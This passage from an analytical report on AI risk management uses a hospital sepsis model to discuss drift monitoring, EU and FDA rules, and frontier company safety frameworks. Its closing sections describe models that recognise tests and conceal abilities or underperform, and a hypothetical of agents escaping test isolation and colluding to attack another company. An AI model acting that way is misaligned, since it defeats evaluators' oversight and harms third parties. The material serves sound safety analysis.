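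Adding risks together also requires a common unit. The vendor can add deaths from missed alarms to deaths among patients whose nurse was busy with a false alert, but it can't add either to a breach of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most capable models mostly judge each risk separately and leave the total implicit. Ziosi and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. For risks to life, it surely should, since otherwise a very safe billing function could compensate for a dangerous alarm.

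Adding the estimates for separate hazards can also understate the total risk. If the vendor assesses missed alarms on the assumption that nurses are alert, and alert fatigue on the assumption that the alarms work, neither figure includes the patients who die when both assumptions fail. Small harms can accumulate as well. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly, so assessing posts one at a time would never reveal a serious risk.

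### Who should set the level

The vendor earns €2 million a year from the hospital group, and the patients bear the risk. Most of them also benefit, but those at the tenth hospital don't, and nobody asked them. A company in that position has an obvious reason to set a lenient limit. But it also has some claim to be involved in the decision, because it knows what the technology can do and what a further improvement would cost.

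Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it. AI companies mostly set their own criteria, and for general-purpose models these are usually capability thresholds, not limits on harm. Different companies can therefore call different levels of risk acceptable. A hospital comparing two sepsis models might find that both "meet the acceptance criteria" even though one vendor's criteria allow 1% of patients to die from late treatment and the other's allow 4%.

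Public bodies face pressure too. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) presents its revised principles as a way to enable innovation and growth, and as a step in its response to a taskforce that had called for a revised view of tolerable risk. The draft keeps the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. But inspectors would stop asking for improvements once the yearly radiation dose to people outside a site was below 0.1 millisievert, a tenth of the legal limit, instead of the current 0.02. ONR (2026) says it will update the framework again once a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

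The advantage of this process is that outsiders can see the change and object to it. The regulator published the old and new figures side by side, gave its reasons, and invited comments from the public, trade unions and industry until 18 September. A sepsis vendor that raised its limit from 2% to 3% would not have to tell anyone outside the company, except perhaps a notified body.

Some researchers whom Ziosi and colleagues cite want the public to help set the criteria for AI, for example through panels that represent several groups. Patients on such a panel could say whether a fall from 3% to 1% at nine hospitals is acceptable when the tenth stays at 3%, and how long the vendor may take to correct the difference. They could decide this without being able to check the vendor's estimate of 48 deaths. The vendor would have to ask them before it had results to defend, and publish the limit they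 agreed on.

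## Reassessing when the system or its surroundings change

An assessment that meets its criteria may no longer meet them a few months later. The fourth assumption behind the older methods is that a system stays the same between reviews. A learning system can violate this assumption even if nobody changes the software. For example, the sepsis model's results depend on the records it uses and how nurses respond to it, neither of which the vendor controls.

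### Four kinds of change

| Change | How it shows itself | What it invalidates |
|---|---|---|
| New input data | More missing or unknown values, or a different mix of patients | The miss rate in the risk analysis, which came from older data |
| Retraining or a supplier's update | Different scores for the same records | Tests of the model, and of any control that depends on its scores |
| Changed user behaviour | Slower responses, more dismissed alerts, use on new wards | The estimate of how many missed cases staff catch, and sometimes the description of intended use |
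| Feedback into training data | Fewer recorded cases among patients like those the model used to catch | The training data and the test data together |

A supplier can update its software without notice. Suppose the vendor uses another company's software to turn doctors' notes into data the model can read, and the supplier replaces that software overnight. The sepsis model keeps the same version number but now receives different inputs. The vendor could detect the change by running the same 200 stored records through the whole system every night and comparing the scores. That check would not reveal new laboratory codes, because the stored records contain the old ones, so the vendor also has to monitor the live data.

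Tests of the model don't detect changes in user behaviour. If nurses come to rely on the alerts, the model can keep catching 80% of cases while deaths from late treatment double.

Feedback is the hardest of the four to notice. If patients saved by the alerts have no sepsis diagnosis in their records, a retrained model that ignores their symptoms will look correct when the vendor tests it on those records. The vendor can keep a test set from before the software was in use, or ask doctors to review a sample of treated patients without knowing whether there was an alert.

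A change in one AI system can also affect another that uses its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The scores no longer mean what they did when the second system was tested, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

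### What the frameworks require

Under the "dynamic" principle, ISO/IEC advise organisations to set up structures and measures to identify emerging risks, trends, technologies, uses and actors. "Uses" is broad enough to include a nurse's habits in using a system. But the principle doesn't specify what to measure or how often.

The NIST framework, which is voluntary, is more specific about who does what. Under Govern 1.5, the organisation assigns roles for monitoring and decides for itself how often to review its risk management. Manage 3.2 covers the monitoring of pre-trained models that a company builds into its own system, so it would include some silent updates to those models. Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that includes user feedback, incident response and change management.

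Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so they cannot just wait for complaints. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would apply to CERRE's hospital. A medical device company can build this into its existing monitoring plan if the protection is equivalent.

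The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. CERRE points out that whoever makes such a change can become the provider. A hospital that retrained the sepsis model on its own records might therefore take on the vendor's duties.

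Routine updates are hard to classify. CERRE gives the example of a company that periodically retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups. In another example, the company only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the risk. CERRE recommends that the Commission publish criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical devices already does for software. Clear lists would suit Apple and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, but would also benefit a hospital.

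The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only a change "to an AI system". New laboratory codes and less attentive nurses change the risk without changing the system, so on a plain reading neither can be a substantial modification, even if patients are harmed. The Act relies on monitoring and the risk management duties in Article 9 to address these changes.

Under the AI Act, providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, the Act's own reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The Act also bars providers from altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless they have first informed the authorities. A provider that quickly retrains its model after a death could break this rule, so it should at least keep a copy of the old version.

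### The machine-learning guidance for medical devices

The most practical guidance for the sepsis vendor is ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June (ISO, 2026). It explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, but adds no requirements to that standard. It excludes large language models and generative AI, so it would not cover a feature that writes patient summaries.

Under CEN's final draft *Medical devices* (2026), the manufacturer first considers whether safety depends on monitoring the device's performance. If it does, the risk management plan must include the monitoring methods and the data to collect. If safety depends on retraining, the plan should set out what would trigger it, how often to check for those triggers, and what the retraining involves. The manufacturer should also document the acceptable range of performance and consider "silent" failures, in which the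 device stops working properly without alerting the user.

CEN also recommends provisions for returning to an earlier version, which the manufacturer can rehearse by simulation. This is a good safeguard against a bad update, but it would not help with the laboratory codes, because the earlier version cannot read the new codes either.

The published text treats improving the original concept, retraining and continuous learning as separate options with different risks, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by NSF, a testing and certification organisation. NSF considers the post-production guidance one of the text's strengths but criticises it for mentioning thresholds for detecting drift without developing them, which leaves vendors to calculate their own.

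### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that needs retraining twice a year, this would be slow. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve planned changes together with the device, in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

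- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, whether it happens automatically, and whether every customer gets the same version.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

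The maker can release the update without a new submission as long as it follows the plan and the update passes its tests.

The sepsis vendor could plan to retrain the model whenever a laboratory changes its codes. The protocol might require the new version to catch at least 80% of 500 recent confirmed cases and to meet a separate minimum for each hospital. Extending the model to children would not belong in the plan, because the FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use.

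If the protocol lets each update be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates can take the model from 80% to 70% without failing a test. The vendor should therefore compare every update with the version the regulator originally reviewed.

EU law allows something similar, since a change that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write the initial assessment. A broad plan saves work later, but one that said only "improve the model with new data" would give a notified body almost nothing to check. The FDA's three parts are a good template for writing a plan specific enough to check.

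Neither approach covers changes that nobody at the company decides to make. For example, a vendor with an approved plan for new codes still has to find out that the codes have changed.

### How long a fall in performance stays hidden

Suppose the hospital group introduces a new form for recording vital signs. The model can no longer read some of the entries, and the share of sepsis cases it catches falls from 80% to 65%. It now misses 1,400 cases a year instead of 800. If staff still catch 40% of those, 840 patients get treatment late and 84 die because of the delay. Those deaths amount to 2.1% of sepsis patients, just over the vendor's limit of 2%.

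The vendor can detect the fall by counting how many confirmed cases the model caught, but a bad run can also happen by chance. It therefore has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to notice a real fall. The approximate number of confirmed cases it needs is

*n* = [(*z*α√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the old rate, 0.80, and *p*₁ is the new one, 0.65. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, *z*α is 1.645. For a 90% chance of detecting the fall (the test's "power"), *z*β is 1.282. The top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.400 + 1.282 × 0.477, or about 1.27. Dividing by the difference between the rates, 0.15, gives 8.46, and squaring that gives about 72 cases.

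The whole group has 72 sepsis cases in about a week. A single hospital with 400 cases a year takes 66 days to reach that number, and by then the model has failed to flag about 11 patients it would have caught before the change.

Smaller falls take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires about 590 cases, which takes nearly eight weeks for the group and almost a year and a half for one hospital. Detection time also depends on the starting rate. At the hospital where the model catches only half the cases, a fall to 35% would take 92 cases, or 12 weeks, to detect. A vendor that compared that hospital with the group's 80% would get an alarm every time.

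Repeated testing also causes false alarms, about two or three a year if each weekly test has a 5% chance of one. Reducing the chance to 1% cuts false alarms to one every two or three years but raises the requirement from 72 cases to 106. Collecting that many takes about ten days for the group, three days longer than before, which seems worthwhile.

These times assume that the hospital knows immediately who had sepsis. If confirming diagnoses takes six weeks, the group's result arrives after seven weeks instead of one. If the hospital confirms only half the cases, collecting 72 takes twice as long.

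Missing diagnoses can also hide the fall completely, because staff are more likely to overlook sepsis in a patient who had no alert. If 100 patients have sepsis after the change, the model might catch 65 of them. If the hospital then records a diagnosis for all 65 but for only half of the 35 the model missed, the model appears to catch 65 of 82.5, or 79%. A vendor that expected 80% would conclude that the rate had not fallen. The fall would be visible if the vendor had measured the old rate from similarly incomplete records, because that rate would have been 89%.

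The vendor can check the model's inputs without waiting for diagnoses. The group admits about 274 patients a day, so if the share with unreadable vital signs rises from 1% to 20%, the daily count goes from about 3 to about 55, which anyone would notice by the next morning. This check gives an early warning but can't show how many sepsis cases the model now misses, so the vendor also needs to compare the model's predictions with diagnoses.

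### Evidence from models in use

Alerts from sepsis software increased within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers did not check which alerts were correct. Some of the increase may reflect sicker patients, but nurses still had to deal with the extra alerts.

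Other models decline only slightly. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötleş, Oh and colleagues, 2021) followed a model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection through its first year of live use. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records. The researchers traced most of the gap to differences between the live data feed and the research database, and less to changes in patients or treatment. This gives the sepsis vendor another reason to check the data links first.

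In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from four industries and tested them on later data. Performance got worse over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. They did not retrain the models, so the figure applies only to models left without maintenance. It includes every model that declined, whether or not it became unsafe.

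The evidence on feedback comes from simulation. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate doctors acting on a model's predictions, then retrained the model on the altered records. With sensitivity held at 90%, specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag) fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining. The size of the drop depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both. Even so, the fall in specificity is a good reason not to retrain automatically on a hospital's own records.

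### When to reopen the assessment

A yearly review is too slow for changes that can harm patients within a week. The sepsis vendor could agree with the hospitals to reopen the assessment when any of these things happens:

- The count of caught cases fails its test, for the group or for one hospital.
- The share of missing or unknown values doubles.
- The stored records get different scores and nobody had planned a release.
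- In a regular sample of sepsis patients without an alert, the share whom staff caught in time has fallen by ten percentage points.
- A hospital uses the alerts for new patients or connects them to other software.
- A system that supplies data to the model, or uses its output, changes.
- The vendor plans to retrain on records from after the launch.
- Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis or a new way of treating it.
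- A patient comes to harm through a chain of events that is not in the risk file.

The team then repeats only the steps that the change has invalidated. As a first response, it should warn the wards the same day and ask nurses to check patients more often while the vendor looks for the cause, rather than automatically switch the model off. At 65% the group has 84 deaths a year, still fewer than the 120 before it bought the software, and nurses who have come to rely on the alerts may catch fewer cases without them than they once did.

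## General-purpose models: when there is no single intended use

The sepsis vendor knows which wards use its model and what nurses do when an alert arrives, so it can list the events that should reopen its assessment. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where its model is used or how people act on its output, because the model can do many different tasks and other companies build it into their own products.

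The software that turns doctors' notes into data for the sepsis model might run on a general-purpose model. The developer of that general-purpose model receives text and sends text back, and cannot tell that leaving out one symptom will lower a patient's score, or how likely a nurse is to notice the error. On the same day, the model may write code for a bank, mark school essays and answer questions from someone planning a crime.

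Most of the steps described so far depend on a single intended use, which the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have. The developer cannot look for misuse by going through a statement of intended purpose phrase by phrase, because there is no such statement. HAZOP has no design intent to work from. An event tree needs the number of people exposed and the chance that someone catches a mistake, and both differ from customer to customer.

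Ziosi and colleagues add that a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software that customers combine with it. Customers who train a model further on their own data also become developers to some extent, so it is unclear where one company's assessment should end and the next one's begin. Developers learn little about how their models are used after release. Some publish usage summaries, but researchers often have to rely on surveys, voluntary reports and public registers to work out where companies use the models.

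A developer can ban certain uses and train the model to refuse them. This reduces misuse, but the assessment still has to cover those uses. In one public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU market. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

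The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that have not signed have the same duties but must show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was to begin a year later.

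The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. That part follows the usual order of identifying the risks, analysing them, and deciding whether to accept them.

A signatory always has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also draws up its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with the help of an appendix of risk sources. These sources include a model's abilities, such as evading human oversight; its tendencies, such as colluding with other AI systems; and its circumstances, such as the number of users and the tools it can access. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how harm could occur.

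In the analysis, the developer combines outside information, such as incident records and expert interviews, with tests of the model. Some tests must be open-ended, to reveal unexpected behaviour. The developer then models how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. After release, the developer normally gives independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It can delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

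To decide whether the risks are acceptable, the developer defines "tiers" for each one. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The developer also adds a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get round the safeguards. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

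Before release, the developer explains its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, including the conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months.

The Code's weak point is its tiers, which a signatory must define by what the model can do. Adding risk estimates is optional. A signatory can therefore estimate the probability of a deadly attack in one part of its report and base its decision on a test score in another. The Code does require a justification of how the tiers keep the risk acceptable, so a lot depends on how hard the AI Office presses signatories for that justification.

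### Company frameworks and capability thresholds

Companies were using such tiers before the Code existed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve developers that have done so. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

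Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger set safeguards. The company chooses a few kinds of catastrophe, typically two to four, and describes the ability that would make each one much easier to cause. It tests its models for that ability and decides in advance what to do if a model has it. Meta mainly uses thresholds to decide when to stop release or development. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last.

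California now requires large developers to publish a risk framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law could encourage vague promises, because a company cannot easily break a promise to do something "as appropriate".

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a company can check whether a model has reached it before anyone is hurt. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate, but a company can test whether a model helps people with difficult laboratory work and repeat the test on every new version.

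Ziosi and colleagues object that a threshold is only a proxy for risk. It shows that a harm is possible, but not who might want to cause it, what access they have or what defences they would meet. Suppose one user in 10,000 would misuse a certain ability. A model offered to 1,000 vetted customers could be expected to have 0.1 such users, while the same model, with the same test score, could be expected to have 1,000 if it were offered to 10 million people.

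I think a capability threshold is more useful for identifying low-risk models than for judging the risk of models that exceed it. If a model cannot do something dangerous, the number of users hardly matters, and a low score is good evidence of low risk. Once the model has the ability, the risk depends on who can use it and what stops them from misusing it, so the company needs a full risk assessment. A low score is good evidence only if the test drew out everything the model can do, and testers often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.

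Some risks don't fit capability thresholds. A model can treat patients from one ethnic group worse than others without being especially capable, so a test of its abilities would not reveal the problem.

A company can also act before a test shows that a model has reached a threshold. The Code requires signatories to take measures when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable.

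Acting on a forecast gives a company time to build safeguards that take months. But outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a forecast, which may rest on internal data. A rule based on forecasts would let a less careful company predict slow progress and do nothing. Signatories also have to estimate when their models will pass the next tier and explain their assumptions, so the AI Office can at least compare those estimates with what happens.

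### Chinese frameworks

Chinese developers had published much less by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists dated frameworks for five US companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. According to Stelling and colleagues, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had each promised a framework at Seoul but not delivered one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise.

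Ziosi and colleagues cite Chinese proposals, including guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China and a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. It considers where people use a model and the source of the threat as well as the model's abilities. This partly answers the objection to capability thresholds, but the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

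### Marginal risk

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with some baseline without it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company justify releasing a model because it adds little risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

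Comparing a new model with those already available makes sense for a single release decision. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on.

The baseline is a problem because it moves. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Every release can then become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level, which every company regards as small. After ten releases the chance is 2.6%, and after 25 it is almost 11%, although no assessment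 has shown a large increase.

Another problem with Meta's wording is that if two companies' models could both enable an attack, neither does so "uniquely" in the literal sense, so neither reaches the threshold.

Like the sepsis vendor, a developer can avoid most of this by also comparing the total with a fixed starting point.

### Linking abilities to a risk limit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect thresholds to harm. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance of a specified loss, and then chooses two kinds of measurable indicator. Key risk indicators are proxies for the level of danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, while key control indicators are proxies for how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get round them.

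In one fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on the cybersecurity test Cybench must have a certain level of protection against theft. Together, the score threshold and the protection are meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and control) determine the third. Suppose the developer tolerates a 1% yearly chance of the loss, and thieves would have a 10% chance of causing it with a stolen model. The developer then has to keep the yearly chance of theft below 10%. If a stronger model would give thieves a 50% chance, the limit on theft falls to 2%. A developer that cannot get the yearly chance of theft below 5% has to limit itself to models that would give thieves at most a 20% chance.

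Campos and colleagues are strict about this last case: if the developer cannot achieve the required control, it puts development on hold.

They recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, because better security can take a long time to build and the pressure to release grows once the model exists. They also want developers to watch indicators outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models. If these indicators worsen, a developer might need stronger safeguards for a model that has not changed, a need that a capability threshold would not reveal.

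Deriving the 10% from a test score is difficult. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to make a successful attack more likely by a given amount, and building the test from those tasks. They acknowledge that the link remains difficult to establish. If the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the permitted chance of theft ranges from 33% down to about 3%, which would require very different levels of security. A fixed test also becomes less useful as models improve, because it can't distinguish between models that solve nearly every task.

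Another gap concerns models that are capable of serious harm on their own. Campos and colleagues call for "assurance processes" that would provide positive evidence that such a model will not cause that harm. They note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a process that gave high assurance for large language models.

Still, the proposal improves on a bare threshold because it shows the figure on which the rest depends. An outsider who thinks 10% is too low can dispute it and work out what should change. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as in aviation, but want developers to publish their own until regulators do.

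### How the company frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, turned this proposal into 65 criteria and applied them to the twelve company frameworks. They first published the results in December 2025 and later added notes on changes in 2026. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the score. Within each group, the researchers weighted each criterion by how important they considered it.

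Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
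| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks. OpenAI came second overall with 33%, G42 from the United Arab Emirates came third with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All scored below 25% for stating a tolerable level of risk that an outsider could check. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

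The scores may not reflect how safe a company is, because the researchers assessed documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Companies also get marks for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still get the marks.

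SaferAI also wrote the proposal the criteria are based on, so a company that manages risk well in some other way loses marks. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework.

The ranking depends partly on the equal weights. Without the governance group, OpenAI would lead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. These differences don't change the finding that all twelve fall far short of what SaferAI would expect in aviation or nuclear power.

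Some commitments weakened during the study. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version compares the acceleration only with "historical rates", which nobody can check without knowing which years the company means.

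When Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, but published its reasons at length. The 34% applies to version 2.2, not to Anthropic's current policy.

### Three kinds of open problem

Stelling and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low scores. Most AI companies have not adopted good governance practices, such as risk committees and internal audits, that banks have used for decades. For risk analysis, good methods may not exist yet, which would explain why even the best provisions combined reach only 39%.

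In their review of April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues make a similar distinction for the whole field. They went through the literature on each step of risk management and sorted the open problems into three kinds:

| Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Scientists have not reached agreement | How to design tests that stay valid as models become more capable |
| AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or challenges it | How to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harm |
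| People broadly agree on what to do but have not done it properly | How to keep outside evaluators independent of the companies that pay them |

The distinction is useful because more research will not solve problems of the third kind, and regulators or customers have to insist on a solution. Some of the sorting is debatable. Ziosi and colleagues put the inconsistent use of marginal risk in the third group, which seems generous given that several companies have written the practice into their frameworks.

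The review identifies who could work on each problem but, by design, proposes no solutions. It does not cover monitoring, consultation and record-keeping as separate subjects, so a short list of problems in those areas would not mean that companies have solved them.

One problem is that developers often use their most advanced models internally before anyone else can. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about decisions to use models internally than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect many companies have no formal process for making these internal decisions.

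### Tests that a model recognises

Tests of the sepsis model can mislead because the laboratory codes or the patients change afterwards. But the model cannot distinguish a test from real use, so if the vendor gives it records with altered codes, it will respond as it would in the hospital. The most capable general-purpose models may be able to detect that they are being tested, so evaluators cannot assume that they will behave the same way in use.

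Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced models might conceal dangerous abilities. A model that recognised a test could hide them during the test and use them later.

If a model suspects it is being tested, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times, even though the suspicion may not change its behaviour. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test cases and finds no unsafe behaviour. By the calculation used earlier for the code check, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 900 of those cases, only the other 100 show directly how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper bound from 100 clean cases is about 3%. Those 100 may also be unusual, for example because they were too short to raise suspicion.

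The Code covers part of this. It lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a source of risk, and its definition of deception includes a model deliberately doing worse when it detects a test. Under the Code, test results should also apply outside the test, and a developer might support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. The developer could also report results separately for cases where the model shows signs of suspecting a test and cases where it doesn't, then compare both with a sample of real use. This would still miss cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't show it.

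### Harm during a test

A test can itself be dangerous. Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of 1,000 AI agents at once and intends to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. One agent finds a way out and leaves messages for the others, and together they break into another company's systems.

Companies test whether a model could do harm, but in this case an outside company is harmed during the test. Many agents also cause the harm together, so a test of one agent would probably not predict it. If each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way past its isolation, a tester who runs 100 agents separately has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them do so. With 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one finds a way is about 63%, and once it has told the others, they don't need to find the way themselves.

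Few frameworks would prompt anyone to look for this. Of the four lists compared earlier, only MIT's includes interactions among agents, and a team could consider that category without examining its own tests. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework tracks whether a model can act autonomously for long periods, copy itself or undermine safeguards. Those categories might lead someone to ask whether an agent could escape its isolation, but they describe the abilities of one model. Ziosi and colleagues note that most tests also examine models on their own.

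The Code lists collusion, interaction with other AI systems and evasion of oversight as risk sources, and it asks for lighter tests throughout a model's development. But it requires the full assessment only before release and after certain changes, and it treats tests mainly as a source of information about risk. Campos and colleagues are clearer on timing. They point out that people could lose control of a model while it is still in training, and they include containing AI agents among the safeguards a developer needs before release.

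STPA would probably be the most useful hazard-finding method here, because a team can apply it to the evaluation itself. The team would have to begin by listing the losses to prevent, and damage to other companies' systems should be on that list before the agents start work. Keeping the agents apart is a control action, so the team would also have to ask what could make it fail and how staff would find out.

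## Judging a finished assessment

Buyers, regulators and auditors usually see a risk assessment only after somebody else has finished it. They can't repeat all the work, but they can ask for evidence that would be hard to produce afterwards, such as a dated draft, a test log or the name of the person who could have stopped the release.

### Questions for each step

The examples come from the sepsis model, but most of the questions apply to any system.

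| Step | What to ask | Sign of poor work |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which patients, staff and connected software did the team include? | The file covers the model but not the nurses who use it |
| Criteria | When did the team set its limits, and has it changed them since? | The limit first appears in the document that reports the results |
| Identification | Who took part, and what did they find that was not on a published list? | The hazards have the wording and order of a published list |
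| Analysis | Where does each number come from? | A single figure with no range and no source |
| Controls | When did somebody last test this control where it is in use? | "Nurse checks patient", with no figure for how often that works |
| Evaluation | Does the result hold for each hospital as well as for the group? | Only an average |
| Ownership | Who accepted the remaining risk, and could that person have stopped the sale? | A department instead of a name |
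| Reassessment | What would reopen the assessment, and what is the latest date for a review? | "Periodic review" |

The easiest thing to check is when the criteria were set. If the vendor's limit of 2% first appears in a file from June and the test results arrived in May, the reviewer should ask for an earlier version. A limit can change for good reasons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on changes to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report, so a reader can ask whether the models would have passed under the old ones. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company publishes no such record, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

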